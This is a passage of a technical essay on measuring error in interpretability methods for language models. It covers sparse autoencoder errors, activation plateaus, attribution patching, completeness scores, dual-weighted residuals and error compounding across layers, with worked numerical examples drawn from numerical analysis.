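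However, the errors are not random. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector, and over 90% of its norm, from the original activation. An error can also be systematic without being harmful. Lee and Heimersheim tested "end-to-end" autoencoders, which are trained to preserve the model's output as well as, or instead of, the activation. The autoencoders' reconstructions were far from the original activations but changed the output little. When they made the error vector longer than it originally was, the KL divergence stayed low until a distance of about 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are typically about 82 apart.

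These are older results on a small model from 2019. The 2026 tests on larger models, described below, covered individual feature directions, not reconstruction errors, so they do not settle the debate.

### Plateaus

The flat stretch before the sharp rise is an activation plateau, a region in which changes to an activation hardly affect the output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated early activations in GPT-2 small towards random directions. The KL divergence barely changed until a real activation had been rotated by about 40°, which moves it by 68% of its length, but it rose immediately for random vectors with matching statistics.

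They had a theoretical reason to expect this. When features overlap, each active feature slightly disturbs others, so the network would need to suppress small disturbances while still responding to real features.

They also reported that the output changed sooner when they moved an activation towards another real activation than towards a random one. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) measured the same effect. They found the steepest change at an average distance of about 21 towards real activations and 26 towards random ones, where a typical activation had a length of 56. But moving towards any target also subtracts some of the original activation, and that subtraction has a large effect of its own. When Lee and Heimersheim removed it at layer 6, real and matched random directions had almost the same effect. Heimersheim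 later added a note saying that he was less confident in the directional result, which has held up less well than the plateaus.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found plateaus in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They gradually changed the activation from one prompt into the activation from another, such as from "The house at the end of the street was very" to the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". For unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed nearly constant, jumped, then stayed nearly constant again. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and it was almost absent in untrained models.

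The plateaus seem to come from the MLP layers. In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) ran the same kind of experiment on GPT-2 Large while holding the outputs of different components constant. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The MLPs' Jacobians were small on the plateaus and much larger at the boundaries. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports a related effect. When a vector was added to a model's activations, the part of the disturbance along that vector shrank exponentially over the following layers.

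The broadest test so far is in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). They tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had not seen clear plateaus in Gemma models. They changed activations at layer 2 and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. In an early version of the test, which measured KL divergence, models were up to about 70 times as sensitive to changes in some directions as in others.

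Their main question was whether a network is more sensitive to a feature than to a mixture of features. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sizes of a change along two directions, each as a fraction of the size that would leave the plateau on its own. They fitted the edge of the plateau with the curve

s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ = 1.

If p = 2, a mixture has no advantage or disadvantage. If p is larger, the network tolerates mixtures better than pure directions. Gemma-2-9B gave these averages:

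| Type of direction | Mean p |
|---|---|
| Difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 |
| Common sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect | 2.21 |
| Average difference between unrelated activations | 2.05 |
| Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 |
| Random | 2.03 |

For the matched prompts, p stayed above 2 in all six models, but the effect is modest. With p = 2.42 and two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs to be only about 6% larger than a pure change to leave the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim warn that the plateaus may reflect general robustness instead of error correction, and that a value above 2 does not prove a direction is a feature.

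### What a first-order theory misses

A condition number comes from the slope at one point, so it is reliable only while the slope stays roughly constant. On a plateau it can be wrong by a huge factor. Take the S-shaped function

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(t − 0.5))).

At t = 0 the slope of the output is about 0.0009, so the first-order estimate of the change in output from t = 0 to t = 1 is also about 0.0009. The true change is almost exactly 1. At t = 0.5 the slope is 5, so the estimate for the remaining half-step is 2.5, five times the true change of about 0.5.

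On a plateau, where the output hardly responds to the activations, a circuit can reproduce the output closely while getting much of the activation wrong. The forward error is then small, but the backward error may be large, because only a large change to the activations would produce even that small discrepancy in the output. A high faithfulness score there is therefore weak evidence that the circuit has the right activations.

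Kinks can make the first-order estimate of backward error too small, so a useless circuit looks better than it is. The empty circuit outputs 0, whereas the two-neuron network outputs 3.25 at B. Judging by the slope there, changing the input by 1.14, or 32% of its length, would bring the network's output down to 0. But h₁ switches off on the way, and the network still outputs 1.2 at the predicted input. The nearest input that gives 0 is (0, 0), so the backward error is 100%, about three times the estimate.

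A single kink usually matters less in a large network because there are so many. Janiak and colleagues counted hundreds or thousands of units changing sign between two prompts, although the output seemed to cross only one boundary. In GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim found that more neurons than usual switched on or off near the boundary, so the kinks may matter mainly where they cluster.

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and its output changes little when one score is far ahead. If the two-neuron network's output is a logit difference, the circuit's error at B lowers the probability of the preferred token by 0.082, but the slope would give only 0.045. Softmax also sets attention weights. Shinkle showed that it can produce plateau-like attention outputs on its own, though it did not cause the plateaus in GPT-2 Large.

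KL divergence adds a further complication. Its slope is zero when the circuit matches the network, because the divergence is at its minimum there. For two tokens it begins as

½ p(1 − p) δ²,

where p is the probability of one token and δ is the error in the logit difference. A first-order condition number for KL divergence is therefore always zero at the starting point, and even a perfectly linear set of logits gives a curve that starts flat. That is one reason to check plateaus with ordinary distances as well, as most of these studies did.

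When asked how to tell whether a backward error is small enough for first-order theory, Higham answered that this isn't normally a problem, since an error too large for the theory usually means a very poor solution. Circuit researchers can't rely on this, because they regularly use replacement layers with errors of up to 30%, for which the theory may not hold.

### Measuring along the circuit's own error

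Because a researcher can calculate a circuit's error vector, there is no need to assume that it points in the worst direction. If the circuit changes an activation a by a vector of length s in the direction d, its directional condition number is

κ(d) = ‖F(a + sd) − F(a)‖ / s,

where F is the rest of the network. For very small s this becomes ‖Jd‖, a measure that Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest for studying plateaus. When h₂ is deleted from the two-neuron network, κ is 0.25 on both inputs.

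Multiplying κ by s gives the forward error, so we can't use κ to predict anything new about the input on which we measured it. But κ separates the size of the omission from the network's sensitivity to it. At A, the circuit without h₂ has an error of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, while the circuit without h₁ has an error of 4 × 2 = 8. The second omission is only twice as large, but the network is eight times as sensitive to it.

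We can also compare κ with its value in other directions. The root-mean-square sensitivity over all directions in the hidden layer is 1.43, so leaving out h₂ affects the output much less than a typical change of the same size, and leaving out h₁ affects it more. For language models, the debate over autoencoder errors suggests comparing with differences between real activations instead, because almost any error looks harmful next to noise spread equally over all directions.

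A single value of κ can still fail to reveal a nearby boundary. It is safer to vary the length of the error from zero to well beyond its actual size and plot the effect. If the output stays flat until just past the circuit's error and then jumps, as with the end-to-end autoencoders, a slightly different prompt may move the circuit across that boundary.

The directional number is more useful than the worst case for diagnosing a known error on known inputs, but it gives no guarantee for other inputs, where the error may have a different direction. A guarantee requires a maximum, which we can take over only the changes that the circuit could cause. Numerical analysts call this maximum a structured condition number, and it never exceeds the ordinary one. If only h₂ may change, the structured condition number is 0.25, compared with 2.02 for the ordinary one. Multiplying 0.25 by the size of the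 deletion gives the exact forward errors, 0.5 at A and 1.25 at B.

The restriction doesn't rely on errors cancelling. In the earlier example of 100 connections that each add 0.01 to an output, suppose each comes from a neuron with an activation of 1. The structured condition number is √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1, and the omitted activations have a combined length of 10. The bound is their product, 1, which is exactly how much the output changes when all of them are deleted. The calculation is simple because the neurons feed directly into a linear output. If the omitted neurons are in an early layer, we need the largest slope over every activation the deletion could produce, which is much harder to calculate.

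## Truncation error: accounting for what an explanation leaves out

When a circuit leaves one neuron out of the two-neuron network, its truncation error is the missing term, 0.25h₂. But circuits in language models leave out several kinds of things, and no single measurement covers them all.

### Five sources of error

*Circuit Tracing* explains one prompt at a time with a diagram called an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the output logits, and each edge gives the linear effect of one node on another. Researchers then prune the graph and describe the remaining features in words.

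| Source of error | What the explanation omits | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreconstructed activation | The part of a layer's output that the features miss | Size of the error node, or its effect on the output |
| Pruning | Nodes and edges with little influence | Total influence of the deleted parts |
| Frozen attention | How the network chose which positions to attend to | Zero on the original prompt, so it takes an intervention |
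| Linearised effects | Curvature between two activation values | Run the network with the change and subtract the estimate |
| Loose verbal labels | Differences between a feature's label and its behaviour | Check whether the label predicts when the feature is active |

*Circuit Tracing* keeps effects linear by freezing the attention weights, which set how much each position takes from every other, at the values measured on the prompt. These values are exact for that prompt, so freezing them introduces no error there, but the graph can still leave out the most interesting step. For example, when a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that the model answered "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier. It doesn't show that attention went to the earlier "Sally" because that word followed "Aunt".

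We can measure how much freezing the attention weights leaves out by intervening on the input. In the earlier attention example, where three positions held 0, u and −u, raising the first number by a small δ changed that position's output by δ(1 + 2u²)/3. With the weights frozen at 1/3 each, the change is δ/3. When u = 10, freezing omits 99.5% of the effect.

The error from labels is the hardest to measure. In one common test, used in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a language model reads only a feature's label and predicts whether the feature is active on new text. The result is an accuracy, which we can't convert into an error in the output. Labels are also often too broad. In an addition example from *Circuit Tracing*, a feature thought to represent any sum ending in 5 actually responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

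This list is incomplete. Attribution graphs normally show only active features, so they omit any feature that matters because another feature has switched it off. Some graphs also leave out features before any pruning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces effects from only the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

### Attribution patching: one term of a Taylor series

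The direct way to measure a component's effect is to replace its activation with the one from another input, a test called activation patching. This takes one run per component, and on a prompt of 1,024 tokens the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If an activation changes from a₀ to a₁ and g is the output as a function of that activation, the estimate is

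g(a₁) − g(a₀) ≈ g′(a₀)(a₁ − a₀).

This estimate is a Taylor series cut off after its first-order term. For example, suppose g(a) = a² and a goes from a₀ = 1 to a₁ = 3. The true change is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, and the remainder is 8 − 4 = 4. The next term of the series, ½g″(a₀)(a₁ − a₀)², is also 4, so adding it would remove the whole error for this function.

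The remainder shrinks quickly as the change gets smaller. From 1 to 1.2, the true change is 0.44 and the estimate is 0.4, so the error falls from 50% to 9%. But patching swaps in an activation from a different input, which is often a large change.

Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. In one, the starting activation lies on a flat part of a nonlinear function, such as the attention softmax, where the slope is close to zero and the linear estimate is therefore too small. In the other, a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. For example, if the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. If the linear estimate makes the indirect effect 10% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is only 0.1.

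The improved method, AtP\*, addresses both problems. It recomputes the attention softmax exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To disrupt cancellation, it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

### Integrated gradients as numerical integration

Measuring the slope at several points between the two activations also reduces the remainder. The integral that links backward error to forward error would give the exact change, but it requires the slope at every point. Integrated gradients replaces the integral with a sum over a few evenly spaced points. The results below are for g(a) = a², with each step using the slope at its left end.

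| Steps | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 0.4 |

Attribution patching is the one-step case. Halving the step size halves the error, so we can estimate the error without knowing the true answer. Going from two steps to four raises the estimate by 1, so the four-step estimate should still be about 1 too low. Adding 1 gives 8, which is the exact answer here. Numerical analysts call this correction Richardson extrapolation.

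In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) use integrated gradients with ten steps. Their formula includes the slope at the patched activation but not at the original one, so for a² it would give 8.4 instead of 7.6. They found that attribution patching was accurate for most features and error nodes, but underestimated effects in the first MLP and in the early residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Integrated gradients was much more accurate for those components, but it takes more compute, partly because a node and the nodes that depend on it need separate passes.

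Choosing better points can help more than adding steps. For a², the trapezoidal rule uses only the gradients at the two ends and gives (2 + 6)/2 × 2 = 8. But it fails badly when the output is flat at both ends. On the S-shaped function from the discussion of plateaus, the output rises by almost exactly 1 between t = 0 and t = 1, while the trapezoidal estimate is 0.0009. Left-endpoint sums give 2.5 with two steps, 1.32 with four and 1.002 with ten. The error doesn't halve each time the number of steps doubles, because sums with few steps are too coarse to resolve the jump. Comparing the results from two step sizes can catch this and takes little compute.

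### How AtP\* estimates its remaining error

Even the improved method can overlook a component, so Kramár and colleagues also estimate how large an overlooked effect could be. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside the components that AtP\* ranks highest, for instance the top 1,024.
2. Patch many random subsets of components and record how much each subset changes the output.
3. For each remaining component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of those with it. The difference estimates the component's own effect.
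4. Use a statistical test (Welch's t-test) to find the smallest threshold that, at a chosen confidence level, no remaining component's effect exceeds.

They report these limits at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. In one test on the language model Pythia 12B, the limit came close to the largest missed effect fairly early in the sampling.

The test assumes that the effects of different components roughly add up and that the measurements roughly follow a bell curve. It also bounds the effect of each overlooked component separately. If 1,000 overlooked components each changed the output by 0.01 in the same direction, each effect would be below a threshold of 0.02, but together they would change the output by 10. To bound the truncation error of a whole circuit, a researcher still has to ablate everything outside it at once.

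### Error nodes and two scores for them

Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, matches verbs to subjects. When they included error nodes in their feature circuits, 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison favors the feature circuits, because an error node contains a whole vector and a neuron contains a single number. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely reduced performance, while removing those from the MLP and attention layers did less damage.

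*Circuit Tracing* also adds the errors back. Without them, its best replacement model for the 18-layer network predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of prompts, which excluded those the original got wrong and those that were too easy. The researchers build a "local replacement model" for each prompt they study, adding each transcoder's error on that prompt as a constant and freezing the attention weights. Its output on that prompt then matches the original's exactly. The researchers compare it to a Taylor approximation, since it is exact at one point but may diverge from the original elsewhere.

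An exact match achieved in this way proves little, so *Circuit Tracing* measures how much of the graph's influence comes from error nodes. It takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges entering each node to add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of direct influences, then A² contains the influence along paths of two edges, A³ along paths of three, and so on. The total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

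where I is the identity matrix. The graph has no loops, so the terms become zero once they exceed the longest path, and this series has no truncation error of its own.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through features. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages, across nodes, the share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, weighting each node by its influence on the output.

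Suppose that a feature gets 75% of its input from the tokens and 25% from an error node, and that the output gets 80% of its input from this feature and 20% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The feature has weight 0.8 and the output has weight 1, so completeness is

(0.8 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.80) / 1.8 = 0.78.

*Circuit Tracing* compares cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the outputs of all later MLPs, with ordinary per-layer ones. The paper reports the scores below alongside a link to one example graph, so they may describe that graph rather than an average. It reports the path lengths alongside a different example.

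| Transcoder type | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

Path length explains most of the difference in replacement scores. If every step of a path keeps a fraction c of the influence, n steps keep cⁿ. That gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the cross-layer graph and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the per-layer one, close to the reported values. Per-layer transcoders keep almost as much influence at each step, but their paths are longer, so errors can enter at more steps.

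The same scores can measure the cost of pruning if deleted nodes count as errors. *Circuit Tracing* gives these figures for one prompt about an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to 137 worsens the score by only 0.04, while going from 55 to 27 worsens it by 0.12. Most readers would probably accept the first reduction and hesitate over the second.

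### What the scores can hide

Both scores ignore signs, which can make errors look less important than they are. Suppose two features contribute +5 and −4 to an output and an error node contributes +1. The output is 2, so half of it comes from the error, but by absolute value the error's share is only 10%. Splitting features into more nodes that partly cancel can lower this share further. The error at each layer and position stays in one node, so its parts cancel before the absolute value is taken.

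A signed measure can also exaggerate the error when the target feature's activation is small, because the gap is divided by that activation. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators, checks how closely the contributions in a graph add up to the target feature's activation. In 80 graphs of FLUX.1[dev], the median gap was 20.3% before pruning and 24.3% after. For SD3.5-medium, it was about 42% both before and after. Much of the difference between the two models came from the division, since SD3.5-medium's features were about ten times weaker. Leaving out the 45 weakest of its 80 graphs lowered its median gap before pruning to 26.5%.

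Scores from different kinds of prompts are also hard to compare. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) computed completeness and replacement scores for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. Both scores rose with conversation length, and the cause is not yet known. Longer conversations might spread the computation over more features, so a higher score would not necessarily mean a better explanation.

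### Comparisons from late 2026

In *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which features of a cross-layer transcoder are active. They trained all four on the language model Qwen3-8B-Base with dictionaries of the same size and scored them on the same 100 prompts. Their own method fixes the total number of active features for each token but lets the number vary between layers.

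| Method | Active features | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK came first on every measure, though by small margins. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but ranked second on both graph scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid the error nodes. Completeness is close to 0.9 throughout even though more than a quarter of the variance is unexplained, so a high completeness score doesn't mean the features reconstruct the activations well.

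A month earlier, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) had asked in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* whether circuits need transcoders. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B and passed the result through a trained linear map. The pruned neurons matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but reconstructed the activations much less accurately. One family of transcoders had a higher replacement score than the neurons at practical numbers of active features, but another did not.

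Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. The neurons may have had an advantage because their linear map was trained partly for low KL divergence. Even so, three reasonable measures of the same omission can give different answers about which explanation leaves out the least. The relevant quantity for the network's output is each error multiplied by the network's sensitivity to it.

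### The dual-weighted residual

Numerical analysts already use such a quantity for differential equations. To calculate the drag on an object in a fluid, an engineer divides the fluid into small cells and computes an approximate flow. This approximate flow doesn't satisfy the equations exactly, so each cell has a residual. Some residuals affect the drag strongly and others hardly at all, so their overall size is a poor guide to the error in the drag.

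Becker and Rannacher (2001), in *An optimal control approach to a posteriori error estimation*, multiply each local residual by a weight that measures its effect on the quantity of interest. The weights come from a second, linear problem called the adjoint or dual problem. Rannacher, in *Adaptive Finite Element Methods for Partial Differential Equations*, writes the resulting estimate as

error ≈ Σ ρ_K ω_K,

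where ρ_K is the residual in cell K and ω_K is its weight. This is the dual-weighted residual. Rannacher tested it on the drag on a cylinder, and on four meshes the estimate was between about 1.3 and 2.1 times the true error.

The method also works for ordinary systems of equations, and a neural network is one if we treat each layer's computation as an equation for its output. Freno and Carlberg (2018) warn in *Machine-learning error models for approximate solutions to parameterized systems of nonlinear equations* that the adjoint problem can take a lot of computation to solve, because it has as many unknowns as the original system. In a neural network, solving it takes only one backward pass, because the solution is the gradient of the network's output with respect to each layer's output.

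The same product already appears in circuit tracing. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* defines the direct effect of an error node as the gradient multiplied by the error vector. If we also include effects that travel through later features, and add up all the error nodes, we get

output of the network − output of the replacement model ≈ Σ zₗ · eₗ,

where eₗ is the transcoder's error at layer l and zₗ is the gradient of the replacement model's output. This is a dual-weighted residual, with one twist. The network's activations take the place of the approximate solution, and the replacement model supplies the equations that they fail to satisfy.

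Suppose a two-layer network computes u = 2 and then y = u² = 4. The replacement for the first layer gives 1.9, and the replacement for the second computes 3.5u − 2.8. Without error nodes, the replacement model outputs 3.5 × 1.9 − 2.8 = 3.85, which is 0.15 too low.

| Layer | Network's value | Transcoder's value on the network's activations | Error e | Gradient z | z × e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
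| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.2 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.20 |

The products add up to exactly the true gap, 0.15, because the second replacement is linear. In a real replacement model with frozen attention, the estimate stays exact unless removing the errors switches some feature on or off. Adding absolute values instead, as the replacement score does, would give 0.55 and hide that the two errors mostly cancel.

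The textbook version evaluates the network's own equations at the replacement model's activations. The residuals are then 0.1 and 1.9² − 3.85 = −0.24, the gradients are 3.8 and 1, and the estimate is 0.14. This is 0.01 short of the true error because a first-order estimate can't capture the square of the first layer's error. *Dual Weighted Residual-driven adaptive mesh refinement to enhance biomechanical simulations* (2025) includes a similar remainder in its formula for deforming tissue. Rannacher makes the remainder much smaller by averaging two kinds of residual, and proves this using the error formula for the trapezoidal rule.

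The methods that Becker and Rannacher study produce residuals that vanish in every direction the mesh can represent, which helps sharpen the error estimate. Transcoders don't guarantee this property, so the benefit may not carry over. Freno and Carlberg also class the dual-weighted residual as an indicator rather than a bound. A related bound exists, but it is often too loose to be useful, and *Signed QoI Gaps for Goal-Oriented Error Estimation* (2026) calls it potentially "very pessimistic".

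Engineers use the estimate mainly to refine the mesh, splitting the cells that contribute most to the error. Circuit researchers could allocate features the same way. Zhuo and colleagues' method moves active features towards the middle layers, where reconstruction is hardest. Weighting the errors by the gradient would instead move features to the layers where better reconstruction changes the output most, which may be different layers.

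### Does the error shrink as dictionaries grow?

Adding terms to a convergent series eventually makes the truncation error as small as we like. A larger dictionary resembles a longer series, but its error may not fall to zero. As *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports, Leo Gao and co-authors found that the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders best fits a power law plus a constant:

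error = c + b n⁻ᵖ,

where n is the number of features. The term b n⁻ᵖ shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the floor c remains.

The floor may come from the part of the error that a linear formula can't predict from the original activation. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* tracked this nonlinear part in the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew over several orders of magnitude with the number of active features held fixed, so nearly all of the improvement came from the linear part. In some other layers, the nonlinear part fell a little.

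The nonlinear part also seems to contain fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part. A better way of choosing feature activations reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Both parts worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. Allowing more features to be active at once reduced the nonlinear part but made the graph more crowded.

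Zhuo and colleagues fitted simpler power laws, without a constant term, to their cross-layer transcoders. Unexplained variance fell in proportion to m^−0.16, where m is the number of features per layer, and to k^−0.13, where k is the average number of active features per layer. Doubling m therefore reduces unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling k reduces it by about 9%.

These rates are predictable but very slow. Halving the unexplained variance by enlarging the dictionary alone would take about 76 times as many features (2^(1/0.16)). Reducing it from 27% to 1% would take about 900 million times as many.

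Even that assumes there is no floor, and these experiments could hardly have detected one. The dictionaries ranged only from 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer, a factor of four. Over that range, a curve that eventually levels off at 15% can stay within 0.2 percentage points of the fitted power law. Telling the two apart would take much larger dictionaries, which Zhuo and colleagues say they could not train because of the computation required.

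## How errors add up across layers

When a replacement model runs without error nodes, each layer receives activations that already contain small errors from earlier layers. The model's final error therefore depends on how each layer changes the errors it receives, as well as on the errors it adds.

### The recursion

Let h_ℓ = f_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) be the network's activations after layer ℓ, and let ĥ_ℓ = f̂_ℓ(ĥ_{ℓ−1}) be the replacement model's. Adding and subtracting f_ℓ(ĥ_{ℓ−1}) splits the error into two parts:

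ĥ_ℓ − h_ℓ = [f_ℓ(ĥ_{ℓ−1}) − f_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})] + [f̂_ℓ(ĥ_{ℓ−1}) − f_ℓ(ĥ_{ℓ−1})].

The first bracket is the old error after passing through the network's own layer. The second is the local error, which the replacement layer adds. If the layer magnifies any change in its input by at most a_ℓ, and the local error has size at most δ_ℓ, the size E_ℓ of the total error satisfies

E_ℓ ≤ a_ℓ E_{ℓ−1} + δ_ℓ.

Suppose every layer adds an error of 1%, the amplification factor a is the same at every layer, and activations stay about the same size. With a = 1.2, the bound is 1% after one layer, 1.2 × 1% + 1% = 2.2% after two, and 3.64% after three. After n layers, it is (aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1) per cent.

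| Amplification factor | 5 layers | 10 layers | 20 layers | 10 layers, unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 3.2% |
| 1.2 | 7.4% | 26% | 187% | 9.2% |

If each layer adds a 1% error and multiplies the error it receives by 0.8, the total never exceeds 5%, however deep the network is. If the factor is 1.2, the total exceeds the activation itself by the 17th layer. Early layers contribute most to the final error when the factor is 1.2, because the first layer's 1% grows to 5.2% by the tenth layer. With a factor of 0.8 it shrinks to 0.13%, so the last layers contribute most.

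The last column assumes that the local errors are orthogonal, so their squared lengths add rather than their lengths. Random errors in a high-dimensional space would be nearly orthogonal. But sparse autoencoder errors are partly predictable from the activation, so errors in neighbouring layers may well point in similar directions.

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an error already in the stream passes through unchanged (a factor of 1) unless it changes the layer's output. A factor of 0.8 means the change in output cancels a fifth of the error. *Detecting the Disturbance* reports a similar pattern, in which a disturbance shrank exponentially over successive layers.

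The factor by which a layer scales incoming error can depend on the size of that error. On an activation plateau, layers damp small errors and magnify larger ones. Suppose the factor is 0.8 for errors below 4% and 1.2 above that. If each layer adds a local error of 1%, the total passes 4% at the eighth layer and reaches 8.2% by the tenth. If each layer adds 0.7%, the total never reaches 4% and is only 3.1% at the tenth layer.

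Researchers normally measure a transcoder's local error on the original network's activations, but the recursion uses the error on the replacement model's activations. *Circuit Tracing* notes that the replacement model's activations are unlike those its transcoders were trained on. We could use the errors on the original activations instead, but then a_ℓ has to be the amplification factor of the replacement layer, which may be larger than that of the original layer.

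### Rounding errors in neural networks

Numerical analysts have derived the same recursion for rounding errors. El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, track the relative error of every neuron in a feedforward network. To first order, their bound for one neuron is

new error = κ × (error in the weights + largest error in the previous layer) + error in the activation function.

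The factor κ is the product of two condition numbers. One belongs to the activation function and never exceeds 1 for ReLU or tanh. The other measures cancellation in the neuron's weighted sum:

Σ |wⱼhⱼ| / |Σ wⱼhⱼ|.

In the two-neuron network, h₁ at input B is 3 − 2 = 1, so its κ is (3 + 2)/1 = 5. If every first-layer weight is wrong by up to 1%, h₁ can be wrong by 5%, but h₂, which is 3 + 2 = 5, can be wrong by only 1%. The output layer adds two positive terms, so its κ is 1. The bound on the output error is therefore 5%, but the largest possible error is 3.5%. At input A, the bound is 2%, almost twice the true maximum of 1.06%.

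The bound is too large because it treats every neuron in a layer as having that layer's largest error. Over many layers, it multiplies each local error by the largest condition number of every later layer. El arar and colleagues drop this product from their practical algorithm, partly because it is hard to estimate. They instead use each layer's own condition numbers to decide which neurons to recompute in higher precision.

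*LAMP* (2026) points out that worst-case bounds for deep networks grow exponentially with depth, so its method controls local errors instead. Budzinskiy and colleagues analyse rounding errors in the forward pass of transformers.

Measured rounding errors are much smaller than the exponential bounds suggest. *TTrace* (2025), a paper on finding bugs in distributed training, found that relative errors in transformer layers stayed within a small multiple of the number format's precision. Attention even reduced the relative error. Tests on Llama and on Mamba, which is not a transformer, showed similar patterns. This suggests that layers rarely magnify tiny errors by close to the worst-case factor. These results are weaker evidence about transcoders, whose errors can be as large as 30%.

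### How fast a replacement model drifts

*Circuit Tracing* measured this drift directly in an 18-layer language model, using the local replacement model, which matches the original exactly until something changes. The researchers froze the attention patterns in both models, changed the activation at one token, and ran both models forward. At each later layer, they subtracted each model's unchanged activations from its changed ones, which gave one vector of change per model.

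They compared the two vectors using cosine similarity and normalised squared error. Cosine similarity measures agreement in direction, and is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The normalised squared error is the squared distance between the vectors, divided by the squared length of the change in the original model.

One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37°. Two vectors of equal length at this angle have a normalised squared error of

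1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4,

so these figures are consistent with a replacement model that gets the size of the change about right but not its direction. The distance between the vectors is √0.4, or 63% of the length of the true change. That is a large error for a single layer.

The discrepancies compounded over later layers. Agreement in direction declined gradually, while the size of the change could become very inaccurate. The recursion also describes this, but the local error is now the difference between how the original layer and its replacement respond to the same change. Error nodes can't correct this difference because they are constants, so they cancel when we subtract the original activations.

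The researchers suspect that the errors in size come from normalisation. A transformer divides an activation by a measure of its size before passing it to a layer, but the local replacement model keeps the divisor from the original prompt. Suppose a change increases an activation's length from 10 to 15. The real network then divides by 15, and the layer receives a vector of length 1, as before. The replacement model still divides by 10, so its layer receives a vector of length 1.5 and may respond too strongly. The next layer receives this excess and may also respond too strongly.

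The results also depended on the kind of change. The researchers tried changes in random directions, changes in the input directions of the transcoder's features, and changes to earlier features. They consider the last kind the most realistic, because random changes may have little effect on the network, and the replacement model is most sensitive to changes in its features' input directions. For the largest dictionary, with 10 million features, the cosine similarity one layer later was between about 0.6 and 0.8.

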